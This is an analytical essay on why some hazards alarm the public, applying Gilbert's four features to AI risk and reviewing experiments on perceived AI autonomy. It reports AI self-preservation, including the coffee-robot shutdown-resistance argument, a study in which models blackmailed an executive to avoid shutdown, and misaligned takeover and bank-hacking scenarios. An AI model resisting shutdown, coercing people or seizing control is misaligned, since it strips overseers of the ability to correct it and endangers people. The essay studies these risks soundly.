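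COVID-19 caused the most expensive reaction of all. In late March 2020, the US Senate voted 96 to 0 for a relief package of about $2.2 trillion, several times the cost of the Iraq war or the Kyoto Protocol in Sunstein's comparison. By April, governments had told about half the world's population to stay at home. The virus had no intent, but it was sudden and already killing people, and television showed overcrowded hospitals in northern Italy. Anyone could also become a victim within days, and staying at home offered immediate protection.

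COVID-19 alarmed people more than influenza, which is Gilbert's own example of a threat people take calmly. Both are respiratory viruses with no intentions, so something else must explain the difference. COVID-19 was new, spread through populations with no immunity, and was considerably deadlier.

Within weeks, rumours spread that a government had made the virus as a weapon. Gray and colleagues might have predicted this from their idea that people who see a victim look for a culprit. But the shutdowns did not depend on these rumours. American reactions later split along party lines, even though the hazard still had no hostile agent. So a sudden and present danger can produce a strong initial reaction that politics can weaken within months.

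### Tobacco companies

Tobacco is the opposite case, because it does huge harm and has identifiable culprits. Smoking kills about 480,000 Americans a year, more every three days than the September 11 attacks killed. By the early 1950s, researchers had published strong evidence that cigarettes cause lung cancer. The big American manufacturers responded in 1954 with a newspaper advertisement that questioned the evidence and promised to cooperate with health authorities. In 1965, a year after the Surgeon General's report confirmed the danger, about 42% of American adults still smoked.

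Gilbert's theory can explain part of this. The tobacco companies wanted their customers' money and did not want them dead, so they were not hostile in the way terrorists are. Lung cancer also takes decades to develop, and no single cigarette seems dangerous, so the harm was neither present nor sudden. The public did not know how much the companies had hidden until their internal documents came out, mostly in the 1990s. In 2006 a federal judge ruled that the companies had deceived Americans for decades.

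Other differences were at least as important. Smokers enjoyed cigarettes and found it hard to stop, the industry provided jobs and taxes, and many people thought that smokers had accepted the risk. Friedman similarly argues that although motorcyclists are more likely to die than a random American is to be killed by a terrorist, they chose to ride, so voters can reasonably want to protect terrorism's victims first. The importance of choice would also explain why campaigns against second-hand smoke and advertising to children were so effective, since they drew attention to victims who had not chosen the risk.

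Sympathy for victims can differ even when the harm is similar. Friedman points out that Americans addicted to opioids have received much more public sympathy than the victims of crack cocaine did in the 1980s. People could blame the sellers of both drugs, so having a culprit doesn't explain the difference.

A culprit is therefore neither sufficient for alarm, as tobacco shows, nor necessary, as COVID-19 shows. Neither case refutes Gilbert, because his essay doesn't specify how the four features combine. Tobacco is a problem for the theory if any one feature can cause alarm, but not if all four are needed, and the reverse is true of COVID-19. The most natural reading is that each feature adds something, but this is hard to test unless someone specifies how much each one adds.

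### Giving climate change a culprit

Some campaigners have tried to do for climate change what the documents did for tobacco. In 2015 journalists reported that scientists at the oil company Exxon had studied global warming since the late 1970s, although the company later spent years publicly casting doubt on it. Since 2017, dozens of American cities, counties and states have sued oil companies, often accusing them of deceiving the public.

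There is some reason to expect people to worry more about a hazard when they can blame someone for it. The risk consultant Peter Sandman observed in *Risk Communication* (EPA Journal, 1987) that a list of environmental risks ranked by deaths would look very different from one ranked by public alarm. His example was radon, a radioactive gas that seeps naturally from the ground into houses, which was almost certainly deadlier than toxic waste sites but alarmed people much less. People can blame a company for a waste site but not for radon. However, homeowners must pay to deal with radon, while the government or the polluter usually cleans up a waste site, so the expense may also have given people a reason not to think about radon.

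The polls cannot show whether accusing oil companies has raised public concern about warming. Americans' worry rose sharply between 2011 and 2020, but that period included record heat, large wildfires and the Paris climate agreement as well as the Exxon reports. Greta Thunberg, whom Gilbert credited with making warming a moral offence, cannot explain why warming ranked high internationally in 2018, because the pollsters finished their interviews shortly before her first school strike that August. Americans also became less willing to pay a carbon fee between 2021 and 2025, although the lawsuits continued.

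Having a villain to blame might make people more worried about climate change but less willing to pay to address it. People who blame an oil company have less reason to feel guilty about their own cars, so they may find it easier to take the problem seriously. But they may also decide that the company should pay, and become less willing to accept a tax on their own fuel. Researchers could test this by giving everyone the same description of the damage, showing a randomly chosen half evidence of deception by oil companies as well, and then asking separately about worry, a tax on consumers and a charge on oil companies.

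Partisanship would probably limit the effect of blaming the oil industry for climate change. In Friedman's survey, Democrats ranked climate change sixth out of 100 risks as a priority for government spending and Republicans ranked it 69th, although the two parties were about equally accurate about which risks kill the most people. A Republican who trusts the oil industry may reject the accusation. By contrast, nearly everyone in both parties agreed that the September 11 hijackers were guilty.

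### What historical cases cannot separate

In the table of cases, strong reactions are more closely associated with sudden and present dangers than with hostile agents. This is a reason to doubt that people react weakly to climate change mainly because it lacks an enemy, but six cases are too few to settle the question. Four features that are each either present or absent can combine in 16 ways, and adding cost, available remedies, visible victims, novelty and partisanship raises the number to 512. There have been far too few hazards to cover all these combinations, and the factors often occur together. For instance, a sudden disaster usually has visible victims.

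Another problem is that these arguments tend to use cases known for how governments responded, such as ozone depletion, where they acted, and tobacco, where they were so slow to act. Hazards that drew an ordinary amount of concern rarely appear, even though they could count for or against the theory. Anyone who already knows how the public reacted can also classify a hazard to suit their argument, for example by counting climate change as a moral offence or as an accident. Friedman's survey largely avoids the selection problem because most of its 100 risks were selected by death toll rather than public reaction.

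Comparing pairs of similar cases is more informative than compiling a long list. Neither the ozone and climate treaties nor influenza and COVID-19 involved a hostile agent, yet reactions differed enormously within each pair, so other factors can make a very large difference. But without a hostile agent in either pair, these comparisons cannot show how much more alarm one would have caused.

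## How AI risk fits the four features

Unlike most of the historical hazards, AI risk includes both harms caused by an enemy and harms without one. Researchers have described several ways AI could do enormous harm, which differ in whether anyone intends the harm, how quickly it arrives and whether it has already begun. If Gilbert is right, people should react to these harms very differently even when the damage is equally large.

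### Decisive and accumulative catastrophes

The most familiar danger is that hostile people will use AI as a weapon. A terrorist might use it to design a virus, or criminals might use it to shut down a power grid.

An AI system can also be dangerous without an attacker behind it. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) distinguishes two ways this could end in disaster. A decisive catastrophe is an abrupt event that wipes out humanity or permanently ruins its prospects. In an accumulative catastrophe, many smaller disruptions weaken society until a triggering event causes an irreversible collapse.

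To illustrate a decisive catastrophe, Kasirzadeh uses the philosopher Nick Bostrom's thought experiment about a misaligned AI that seizes control. The AI's only goal is to make paperclips, and it might kill people to stop them switching it off, or turn their bodies into paperclips. The example of an accumulative catastrophe is an imagined 2040 in which fake videos, hacked household devices, mass surveillance and the loss of nearly 40% of pre-2025 jobs have together made society fragile.

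Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, describe a slow catastrophe that doesn't even need a triggering event. They start from the idea that economies and governments serve people fairly well partly because they need people's work. The process would run roughly as follows:

1. Companies replace workers with AI because it is cheaper or better, and companies that refuse lose business to those that don't.
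2. Wages, which have made up about 60% of American GDP for over a century, become a smaller share of the economy. People have less to spend, so companies have less reason to make what people want.
3. Governments collect more of their taxes from AI profits and less from citizens. They also rely less on human soldiers and officials, who can refuse orders. Like states that live on oil revenue, they can afford to ignore the public.
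4. Companies that profit from AI use their wealth to influence laws and public opinion, which makes the earlier steps harder to reverse.

People might be richer than ever for a while, through shares or a basic income, but they would have less and less say over what the economy produced. In the worst case, AI systems would outbid them for land and energy until they couldn't afford necessities.

### Scoring the scenarios

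The table gives a rough judgement of how each danger stood in late 2026, with climate change for comparison:

| Danger | Intending agent | Moral offence | Present danger | Sudden change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People attack others with AI | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes |
| A misaligned agent seizes control | Yes, but usually without malice | Unclear | No, apart from early signs | Yes, if it happens |
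| Gradual disempowerment | No | Little | Partly | No |
| Climate change | No | Disputed | Partly | No |

People who attack with AI resemble Gilbert's terrorists. They intend harm, nearly everyone would condemn them, and a blackout or a poisoning comes without warning. The danger is only partly present, because criminals already use AI for hacking and fraud but no terrorist has used it to kill thousands. Pinker (2015), in *Thinking Does Not Imply Subjugating*, doubts that anyone will soon, since an evil genius would have to recruit a team, maintain perfect secrecy and avoid bad luck. That argument is about how likely an attack is, so it doesn't affect the scores. It may also be weaker now, because a capable AI could do much of the work that once required accomplices.

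A misaligned agent is harder to score on intention. Gilbert joked on the Random House site that global warming "isn't trying to kill us, and that's a shame". Whether a misaligned AI would be trying to kill us depends on the scenario. An AI that kills people so that they can't switch it off intends their deaths even if it bears them no ill will, like a burglar who shoots a witness. But in *Sam Harris TED Talk*, Davey (2016) reports that the writer Sam Harris compares the danger to the way people treat ants. Builders who pour concrete over an anthill kill the ants as a side effect, without hating them or needing them dead.

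The builders in the ant comparison are still agents. Unlike a warming climate, they have a plan and could change it if the ants got in the way. People might also judge an AI that harms them as a side effect more harshly than the comparison suggests, since people in Joshua Knobe's studies called a side effect intentional when it did damage. Moncrieff's theory also predicts strong alarm, because a powerful AI could be capable, have many copies and be impossible to buy off.

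People might not see a takeover as a moral offence, because they may not think a machine can do wrong. They might instead blame its developers for recklessness, as they blame drunk drivers. The danger is also not yet present, although the incidents of 2026, in which AI models broke into real companies' systems during tests, were an early sign.

An AI takeover would be sudden, but its suddenness may add little to people's alarm beforehand, because they can't notice a change that has only been forecast. Until it happens, a takeover may therefore cause less alarm than climate change, which is slow but has already brought hotter summers.

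Gradual disempowerment involves no enemy. Kulveit and colleagues write that it could happen without "any deliberate or even agentic action by AIs", because people and institutions would only be following their ordinary incentives. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) likewise classifies gradual loss of control as unintentional, with many agents involved and no single defining event. People have little to be outraged about, since anyone who asks a chatbot for advice instead of paying a lawyer contributes slightly to the process. It may already be partly under way, because people leave some decisions about trading, shopping and logistics to algorithms.

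These scores are nearly the same as those for climate change, and Kasirzadeh makes the comparison directly. Individual greenhouse gas emissions seem minor, but together they can change the climate irreversibly. Kasirzadeh's accumulative scenario would score somewhat higher than gradual disempowerment, because it includes human attackers and ends in a sudden collapse.

Gradual disempowerment may set off even less alarm than climate change because it is harder to measure. Chatonsky (2026), in *Will AI be the risk we chose not to see?*, points out that scientists can track the climate with thermometers, satellites and ice cores, and that AI has no equivalent. Kulveit and colleagues suggest some possible measures, such as AI's share of GDP or the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI mostly makes, but people could miss what these numbers meant if the economy were booming. Disempowerment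 also weakens people's ability to respond, so late alarm would achieve less than it would with climate change. Voters in a hotter country can still pass a carbon tax, but workers whom nobody needs can't usefully go on strike.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that both Kasirzadeh and Kulveit's group imagine a society sliding towards disaster without meaningful opposition. Real people would discuss what was happening to them, organise and push back, and the expectation of powerful AI could cause serious conflict before the technology arrived. This is a good reason to doubt that the slide would go unopposed. But Kulveit and colleagues argue that companies and countries that hold back would lose out to those that don't, so people could object and still fail to stop the slide. Climate change suggests this is possible, since people have worried and campaigned about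 it for decades while remaining unwilling to pay much to limit it.

### Competing predictions

Because Gilbert never specified how his four features combine, different versions of his theory lead to different predictions about AI:

- If an agent is enough to cause alarm, people should already find an AI takeover more alarming than climate change, and much more alarming than gradual disempowerment.
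- If the danger must also be present and sudden, a takeover should cause little alarm until an AI system visibly hurts people. Alarm should then rise sharply.
- If people see developers as the culprits, their anger should go to companies and not to machines. This could apply to gradual disempowerment as well, if people came to believe that companies were knowingly making them powerless.

The last prediction is about whom people are angry with, so it could be true along with either of the first two. Strong alarm about attacks by people using AI would not help decide between the first two, because such attacks have nearly all four features.

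Comparing takeover with climate change is more useful, but people learned about the two in different ways. They have heard about warming for decades, mostly from scientists and politicians, and about robot uprisings mostly from films. A cleaner comparison would be between takeover and gradual disempowerment, with both descriptions ending in humans being permanently powerless. Any difference in alarm would then come from how humans lost power. The two scenarios would still differ in speed, and only one has an enemy, so a careful test would also need a slow takeover by a scheming AI and a sudden loss of control that nobody planned.

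A sharp rise in alarm after an incident would also be hard to interpret. The prediction about presence would account for it, but so would Sunstein's availability explanation, because the incident would give people an example to remember. To help tell the two explanations apart, researchers could test whether people react more strongly to an AI that breaks into a hospital's computers in pursuit of its goal than to an ordinary software fault that does the same damage.

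Tobacco companies publicly questioned the evidence of harm, whereas several heads of AI companies have warned of the danger themselves. Chatonsky notes that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, signed a statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, while continuing to lead the company. This difference could affect blame after a disaster, because such a company couldn't claim ignorance of the risk, though nobody could accuse it of hiding the risk.

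### Is fear of AI a projection?

Several prominent scientists think that people fear an AI takeover because they imagine machines with the motives of humans or other animals. The psychologist Steven Pinker wrote in 2015 that stories about AI takeovers project "a parochial alpha-male psychology onto the concept of intelligence". He argued that intelligence is the ability to find ways of reaching a goal and doesn't supply the goal itself. Humans happen to have both intelligence and a desire to dominate because natural selection produced both.

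In *The Iron Law Of Intelligence* (2015), the evolutionary psychologist John Tooby likewise writes that we "project primate dominance dramas onto AIs". He sees the foreseeable danger in people who use technology to win conflicts. In 2019, the neuroscientist Anthony Zador and the AI researcher Yann LeCun argued in Scientific American's *Don’t Fear the Terminator* that AI never had to evolve and so never developed a survival instinct. They suggest that if we had evolved from orangutans or elephants, we might not assume that intelligence and dominance go together.

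Some writing about AI mistakenly portrays it as human-like. *AI going rogue?* (Bareis, Ackerl and Heil, 2026) reviewed 81 academic papers on existential risk from AI and found that such portrayals were common. One paper supposed that AI would develop motives once it became aware of its own mortality.

But the main argument for taking the danger seriously rests on the instrumental convergence thesis, not on such motives. According to this thesis, many different goals give an agent reason to stay switched on and acquire resources, because both help with almost any goal. The computer scientist Stuart Russell made this argument to LeCun and Zador in an online exchange reproduced in *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*.

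Russell gives the example of a robot whose only goal is to fetch coffee. Suppose it gets 1 point for delivering the coffee and nothing otherwise, and there is a 1% chance that a person will switch it off on the way. Its expected score is 0.99 if it leaves the person alone and 1 if it can first disable the person at no risk. Disabling the person gives the higher score whenever the chance of being switched off is above zero, even if the robot has no hatred, survival instinct or desire for power.

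Zador replied that attacking people is dangerous, since they may retaliate or build other robots to protect themselves. If the attack has a 5% chance of ruining the delivery, the robot can expect only 0.95 points from attacking and should leave the person alone. The argument is therefore much less convincing for a weak robot than for a very powerful one.

LeCun replied that the designers would have to be "unbelievably stupid" to leave out safeguards. They could, for instance, subtract 10 points whenever the robot hurts someone. The robot would then leave the person alone, but it could still get its full point by locking the door to the room with the off switch, unless the designers had also guarded against that. Zador suggested that an all-powerful robot could protect the switch with a force field and would not need to kill anyone. Russell answered that a robot nobody can switch off is one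 of the things researchers are trying to avoid.

So the disagreement is about whether designers will foresee enough of these problems or correct them in time. LeCun pointed out that Facebook had stopped using clicks as the measure of success when choosing what to show people. Russell thought this proved the opposite point, because a large company had given the wrong goal to a system used by billions. Both have a point, since Facebook made the mistake and then corrected it. But a company can't correct a system that successfully resists correction, and the coffee robot has a reason to resist.

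The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, who moderated the exchange, thought the disagreement was partly about how much risk to accept. LeCun and Zador might be satisfied with a 99.9% chance of solving the problem, but Russell would not. With about eight billion people alive, a 0.1% chance of killing everyone amounts to eight million expected deaths, so someone could agree with LeCun about the odds and still want far more caution.

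In Popular Science's *We're told to fear robots*, an excerpt from a 2018 book, Pinker also calls the paperclip story "self-refuting" because it imagines an AI brilliant enough to rearrange matter but too stupid to understand what its makers meant. He later called such a system "artificially stupid", according to ArtsJournal's *Afraid The Robots Will Take Over?*. This objection is hard to reconcile with his own distinction between intelligence and goals. If being smart is different from wanting something, an AI could understand exactly what its makers wanted and still want paperclips. Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, that any level of intelligence can go with almost any goal, is close to Pinker's own argument against the alpha-male picture.

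Some of these replies also relied on AI being limited. Pinker wrote in 2018 that he knew of no projects to build an AI with general intelligence. Several large companies now say this is their aim. LeCun wrote in 2019 that the debate was like arguing about the sex of angels, because there were not yet the beginnings of a design for autonomous AI.

Researchers can now test such systems directly. Chatonsky describes a 2025 study in which Anthropic, an AI company, put 16 leading models into a simulated office and threatened to shut them down. Most tried to blackmail the executive responsible. The researchers designed the scenario to leave the models few other options, so the study doesn't show how often models would do this in ordinary use. But the result is hard to reconcile with Zador and LeCun's confident claim that an AI wouldn't want to take over the world.

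The blackmail could also have come from imitation, a cause that neither side emphasised in 2019. Language models learn from human writing, which is full of people and fictional robots who fight to survive. A model might resist shutdown because it is imitating these characters, rather than because it has worked out that resisting serves its goal. If so, machines could acquire human drives without natural selection, and people who expected human-like motives would be partly right, though for an unexpected reason.

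### Is calm about AI a failure of intuition?

Others think people are too calm about AI. In a 2016 TED talk, *Can we build AI without losing control over it?*, Sam Harris told the audience that he would describe a terrifying and likely scenario, and that most of them would find it "kind of cool". He called this a failure of intuition. He said that nobody would enjoy a talk about a famine that was going to starve their grandchildren, but that death by science fiction is fun (VoiceTube transcript). He admitted that he couldn't summon the right emotion himself.

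Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early researcher on AI alignment, made a related argument about human extinction in general in a 2008 chapter on cognitive biases. He wrote that people seem to think differently when a disaster would kill everyone. Someone who would never hurt a child may then remark that perhaps humanity doesn't deserve to survive. Yudkowsky also warned against imagining AI with human motives, so he accepted much of what Pinker says about projection but still thought the danger was severe.

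If Harris is right, an enemy can attract attention without causing alarm. Agar and Vilaça fear that Skynet will use up people's limited supply of worry, but an audience can be fascinated by Skynet without worrying at all.

People may feel little fear of AI because they have seen little evidence that it is dangerous. Someone who calmly tells a pollster that AI has a 5% chance of wiping out humanity may only mean that they can't rule it out. Their lack of fear may then be a better guide to what they believe than the number they gave. Their calm looks like a failure of feeling only if the number is taken literally, since it would imply 400 million expected deaths.

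The same behaviour can often support either reading. *Why Did We Stop Talking About The AI Apocalypse?*, a March 2026 podcast page from the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy, notes that people moved on from talk of extinction and started using AI to plan their children's birthday parties. Perhaps they got used to a growing danger, like Gilbert's Los Angeles drivers. Or perhaps they used the systems every day, saw nothing terrible happen and reasonably became less worried. Harmless use provides some evidence about present systems but little about much more capable ones.

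A lack of evidence doesn't explain Harris's admission as well, because he had thought about the danger at length and considered it likely. We also have other reasons to distrust feelings about very large disasters. In Galesic and Garcia-Retamero's study, fear stopped rising at about 100 deaths, and better evidence about a disaster that could kill billions would not change that. Still, Harris's account of his own emotions is weak evidence about other people's.

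Fear may also not be the response people need. In research on global warming, worry predicted support for climate policy, and adding fear did not improve the prediction. Someone who never feels afraid of AI could still vote for safety tests, just as people buy life insurance without feeling afraid. So if people are too calm about AI, too little support for safety measures is a more serious problem than too little fear.

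Chatonsky makes that version of the charge. Climate change has the Paris Agreement, a permanent scientific panel and hundreds of billions of dollars in funding, and in June 2026 he saw nothing comparable for loss of control over AI. He calls this difference a moral choice and not a principled one. But he accepts that climate change is the better-understood risk, and scientists have had about forty years to persuade governments of it. A sensible person would expect some of the difference, because the evidence for climate change is much stronger. His comparison also poses a problem for Gilbert, since climate change got the institutions even though it has no enemy behind it.

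Campaigners sometimes try to change feelings directly. In a podcast transcribed by The Singju Post (2026), Sam Harris and the technology critic Tristan Harris draw a parallel with *The Day After*, a 1983 television film that showed Americans what a nuclear war might be like. Such a film can help people feel the importance of something they already have good reason to believe, but a film about a nonexistent danger could frighten them just as much.

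### The origin of a belief and its truth

Both charges explain why people feel as they do, but neither settles whether AI is dangerous. Rejecting a belief only because of its origin is called the genetic fallacy. For example, people may fear snakes because their ancestors did, but some snakes are venomous.

In *The real reason we're afraid of robots* (Los Angeles Times, 2020), the psychologist Iris Berent argues that people instinctively separate minds from physical objects, so a ball that starts rolling by itself astonishes them, but a person who gets up from a couch does not. In her view, a thinking machine frightens people because it breaks this separation, and they mistake their fear for a threat from the machine. She cites the golem, a clay figure of Jewish legend that came to life and rebelled, as a sign that the fear is far older than computers. But she adds that none of this rules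 out a robot rebellion.

Berent thinks people are disturbed by a mind in the wrong kind of body, while Pinker thinks they imagine that machines share the human lust for power. Both explanations are plausible, but neither writer tested one against the other. People can find a psychological reason for almost any belief, including the belief that AI is safe. For example, people who work with AI, own shares in AI companies or enjoy using it have motives not to worry about it.

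The origin of a belief can still show how much weight to give it. The important question is whether people would feel the same way if the danger weren't real. Suppose someone thinks there is a 10% chance that a technology is dangerous, and then learns that the public is alarmed about it:

| Chance of public alarm if dangerous | Chance of public alarm if safe | Probability of danger after learning of the alarm |
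|---|---|---|
| 80% | 80% | 10% |
| 80% | 20% | 31% |

Suppose the probability that AI is dangerous starts at 10%. If the public would be alarmed either way, its alarm is no evidence, and the probability stays at 10%. If the chance of alarm is 80% when the danger is real and 20% when it isn't, alarm raises the probability to 0.08 ÷ (0.08 + 0.18), or about 31%. Stories like that of the golem suggest that people would fear thinking machines even if the machines were harmless, so fear alone is weak evidence of danger. Likewise, calm is no evidence of safety if people would be calm whether or not an AI catastrophe was coming.

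None of this affects arguments that anyone can check. The coffee robot's calculation is right or wrong whatever Russell's motives were, and researchers can repeat the blackmail tests whether or not the results frighten them. A person who concludes that public feeling about AI is unreliable still has to look at that evidence, and the unreliability isn't a reason for either fear or calm.

Knowing what causes alarm is most useful for predicting which dangers people will overlook. If people react more to enemies and sudden events than to the amount of harm, they will probably pay too much attention to some AI dangers relative to others. They could be right to fear a takeover and still overlook gradual disempowerment, even if it were more likely.

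## Experiments that describe AI as an agent

If an agent with intentions is enough to cause alarm, people should fear an AI more when they read that it acts on its own goals. Researchers have tested parts of this prediction by randomly assigning people to read different descriptions of an AI. Some descriptions differ in what the AI can do or choose, and others differ only in how human the wording makes it sound.

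### Robots and assistants that act on their own

In an early experiment, reported in *Can we control it?*, Złotowski, Yogeeswaran and Bartneck (2017) showed Americans a video of robots performing various tasks. They told one group that the robots were autonomous and could disregard human commands, and the other that the robots could only follow commands. *Security Considerations in AI-Robotics* (2023) gives the sample size as 176. People who were told the robots were autonomous thought robots in general were a greater threat to jobs, resources, safety and human identity, and were more opposed to robotics research.

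*Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI* (Pauketat, Shank and colleagues, 2026) reports four larger experiments with preregistered hypotheses and 2,702 American participants. Participants read about Corion, an imaginary AI assistant that does calculations and summarises information. In the autonomous version, Corion could turn itself on at any time. When a breeze cooled the room, it turned itself on, dropped its calculations and spent a long time reading about wind and heat. In the other version, Corion stayed off until somebody turned it on for a new calculation. All participants then read that Corion's boss had blamed it for a mistake and told it to work overtime.

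The descriptions had a very large effect on how autonomous Corion seemed, but a much smaller one on how harmful people thought AI was. In the experiment that varied only autonomy, which had 254 participants, the autonomous version received an average autonomy rating of 75 out of 100, compared with 12 for the other version (*d* = 3.20). The autonomous version raised agreement with statements such as "Robots/AIs may be harmful to future generations of people" by about half a point on a seven-point scale (*d* = 0.28).

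For two later experiments, the paper gives the effect on perceived harm as an F statistic, which compares the variation between groups with the variation within them. When there are only two groups to compare, the square root of F is the gap between their averages divided by the standard error of that gap. The standard error is roughly the standard deviation multiplied by √(1/*n*₁ + 1/*n*₂), where *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the group sizes. So the effect size is approximately

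*d* = √F × √(1/*n*₁ + 1/*n*₂)

The third experiment had groups of 373 and 368 and an F of 10.44, which gives 3.23 × 0.0735, or about 0.24. The fourth had groups of 726 and 725 and an F of 4.10, which gives 2.02 × 0.0525, or about 0.11. The table shows all four experiments, with the other values converted in the same way where necessary:

| Experiment | People | Autonomy: perceived harm | Autonomy: support for bans | Sentience: perceived harm | Sentience: support for bans |
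|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 254 | 0.28 | Not reliable | Not varied | Not varied |
| 2 | 256 | Not varied | Not varied | 0.32 | 0.30 |
| 3 | 741 | 0.24 | Not reliable | Not reliable | −0.15 |
| 4 | 1,451 | 0.11 | Not reliable | Not reliable | Not reliable |

Autonomy raised perceived harm in all three experiments that varied it, so the effect is probably real. But it is small, averaging about 0.16 when weighted by sample size, and it was smaller in the experiments with larger samples. The result of the largest experiment was only just statistically significant (*p* = 0.043).

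The effect may have been small partly because the questions were about AI in general. A reader could find Corion unsettling without changing their mind about other AIs. Pauketat and colleagues asked how much of a mind Corion had, but not whether it seemed dangerous, so the effect on fear of a particular autonomous system could be larger.

Describing AI as autonomous did not raise support for bans on advanced AI in any of the experiments. People who thought AI more harmful tended to favour bans, with correlations of about 0.5 in each experiment. But even if perceived harm fully explained that correlation, an effect of 0.11 on perceived harm would produce an effect of only about 0.06 on support for bans, which is probably too small to detect in an experiment with 1,451 people. The bans also matched the story poorly, because they covered developments such as AI-enhanced humans. Somebody worried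 about an assistant that turns itself on might prefer a rule about off switches.

This differs from the robot experiment, in which autonomy increased opposition to research. The robots' ability to disregard commands may explain the difference, because Corion changed its own goals but did not refuse an order. The video, the different question or the small sample could also explain it.

The paper's combined effect size for autonomy, about 0.7, averages seven outcomes, including how autonomous, sentient and intelligent Corion seemed. Those three effects were far larger than the effect on perceived harm, so the average is not a good measure of autonomy's effect on fear. Two of the other outcomes were about how people should treat AI. In the largest experiment, autonomy made people more inclined to say that AI deserves respect and protection from damage (*d* of about 0.24, by the same conversion),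 about twice its effect on perceived harm. Corion's unpaid overtime may have encouraged this sympathy. Still, the result complicates Gilbert's argument, since treating something as an agent can make people kinder to it as well as more afraid of it.

The results for sentience, the capacity to sense and feel, varied between experiments. In the second, describing Corion as having moods and pleasures made people see AI as more harmful and support bans more. In the third, sentience had no reliable effect on perceived harm and slightly lowered support for bans, and in the fourth it affected neither. Pauketat and colleagues suggest that news about AI had changed, since ChatGPT had come out by the third experiment. They also suggest that readers in the second experiment assumed a sentient Corion must be autonomous, because the text didn't rule that out. The second explanation fits the ratings, since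 participants saw the sentient Corion as much more autonomous (*d* = 1.64). If it is right, the apparent fear of sentience was partly fear of autonomy.

### Whose goals the AI serves

Corion's interest in wind was odd but harmless. *Suspicious of AI?* (Zhao, van Prooijen and colleagues, 2025) came closer to describing a misaligned agent by varying how autonomous an AI was and whether its interests matched those of its users. The paper reports one experiment about shopping and one about banking, with 400 people in each, and a repeat of the shopping experiment with about 400 people each in the United States and China. Greater autonomy and mismatched interests both increased belief in conspiracy theories about AI, such as the theory that it deliberately collects information to control humanity. In most cases, the analysis suggested that this happened partly because people saw AI as a greater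 threat to society.

These results support the idea that an AI's goals matter to people, but it is unclear whether people see the AI or the humans behind it as hostile. A shopping assistant that works against the customer is presumably working for the shop. Half of the conspiracy theories blamed governments, companies or other people who misuse AI. People who believed those theories also tended to believe the ones about AI itself (a correlation of 0.78), so the researchers combined the two kinds into one score, which can't show whether a participant feared the AI or the people behind it.

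The same researchers began with a survey of 300 people. People saw AI as a greater threat to society if they thought it was autonomous (a correlation of 0.28) and a smaller one if they thought its interests matched ours (−0.28). How intelligent they thought it was hardly mattered (0.05). This suggests that people worry more about what an AI might do on its own than about how clever it is. Fear was low overall, though, at 2.8 out of 7 for society and 1.9 for the participants themselves.

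Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, varied an AI's goals more directly. In one of their experiments, about 160 British and American participants read one of three stories in which an AI hacks into bank accounts. They then rated how much the AI and its user were to blame, from 0 to 100:

| Story | Blame for the AI | Blame for the user |
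|---|---|---|
| The user orders the AI to make money by hacking banks | 47 | 87 |
| The user asks for money, and the AI chooses to hack banks | 74 | 50 |
| The AI wants influence over society, and chooses to hack banks to get it | 73 | 49 |

People blamed the AI much more when it chose the crime itself, which resembles how they judge humans who do harm on purpose. The AI in the last story sought money as a means to power that nobody had asked it to seek, which makes it close to the kind of AI safety researchers worry about. But participants blamed it no more than an AI that broke the law to carry out a user's innocent request. With only a little over 50 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a modest difference, but it gives no support to the idea that a sinister motive makes an AI's crime seem much worse.

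Participants blamed the AI less than they blamed a person who did the same thing. When Carro and Lagnado swapped the roles, so that an AI asked a human for money and the human chose to hack banks, participants' blame of the human averaged 94, compared with 74 for the AI in the same role. Other research is divided. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026) summarises one experiment in which people gave fairly similar blame to a human, a group and an AI-driven robot. It also cites one study in which an automated driver got less blame than a human when both made mistakes, and another in which automated drivers got more.

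A further experiment added the company that built the AI. In the version where the AI chose to hack banks, the company had skipped safety tests that could have predicted the problem. People saw the company and the AI as causing the theft about equally. Including the company reduced blame for the user but hardly changed how people judged the AI. So people may be angry at both an AI and its makers, and a company probably wouldn't escape blame by pointing to its AI's independence.

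These experiments measured blame, not fear of another theft. Every version also involved deliberate hacking, so the results can't show whether a theft by an AI alarms people more than an accidental loss of the same amount.

### Human-like wording

Critics often argue that describing AI with words such as "thinks" and "decides" misleads the public. If so, the wording alone might make an AI seem like an agent and therefore more threatening. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* with 815 Americans who had no background in computer science, after excluding people who did badly on a reading test.

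Most participants read seven or eight pages of articles about either language models or recommendation systems, the software that suggests films on Netflix or products on Amazon. The researchers edited each set of articles into a human-like and a neutral version with the same facts. For example, the human-like version said that nobody fully understands how language models "think and make the decisions they do", while the neutral version referred to "the mechanisms behind them". Participants answered questions before and after reading, and the researchers compared how much each group's answers changed.

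A significance test cannot easily show that wording has no effect, because a non-significant result may only mean that too few people took part. Hou and colleagues therefore used Bayes factors, which compare how well two hypotheses predict the data. A Bayes factor of 7 in favour of no effect means that the results were seven times as probable if the wording made no difference as if it did. Someone who began with even odds should therefore put the chance of no effect at 7 in 8. Hou and colleagues treat factors below 3 as inconclusive and those above 10 as strong evidence.

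With the two technologies combined, the evidence favoured no effect on 12 of the 13 outcomes, with Bayes factors between about 4 and 9 (7.1 for losing control of AI). The outcomes included who is responsible when AI causes harm, whether AI will replace experts and whether it is good for society. The evidence was inconclusive only on whether AI would become as good as human teachers.

This is fairly good evidence against a moderate effect, but weaker evidence against a small one. A Bayes factor depends on how large an effect the researchers expect if there is one, and here they treated half a point on a five-point scale as typical. When they analysed the technologies separately, the result on loss of control favoured no effect for recommendation systems (4.9) but was inconclusive for language models (1.9). When they assumed effects half as large, the result was inconclusive for both. The study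 could therefore have missed an effect as small as Corion's.

The most likely reason for the weak effect is that the edits changed the articles' wording but not their claims. Both versions described the same systems with the same abilities, whereas the autonomous and non-autonomous assistants in the Corion experiments could do different things. People who use a chatbot every week also have plenty of other evidence about what it is like, and may not care whether an article describes it as answering a question or producing an output.

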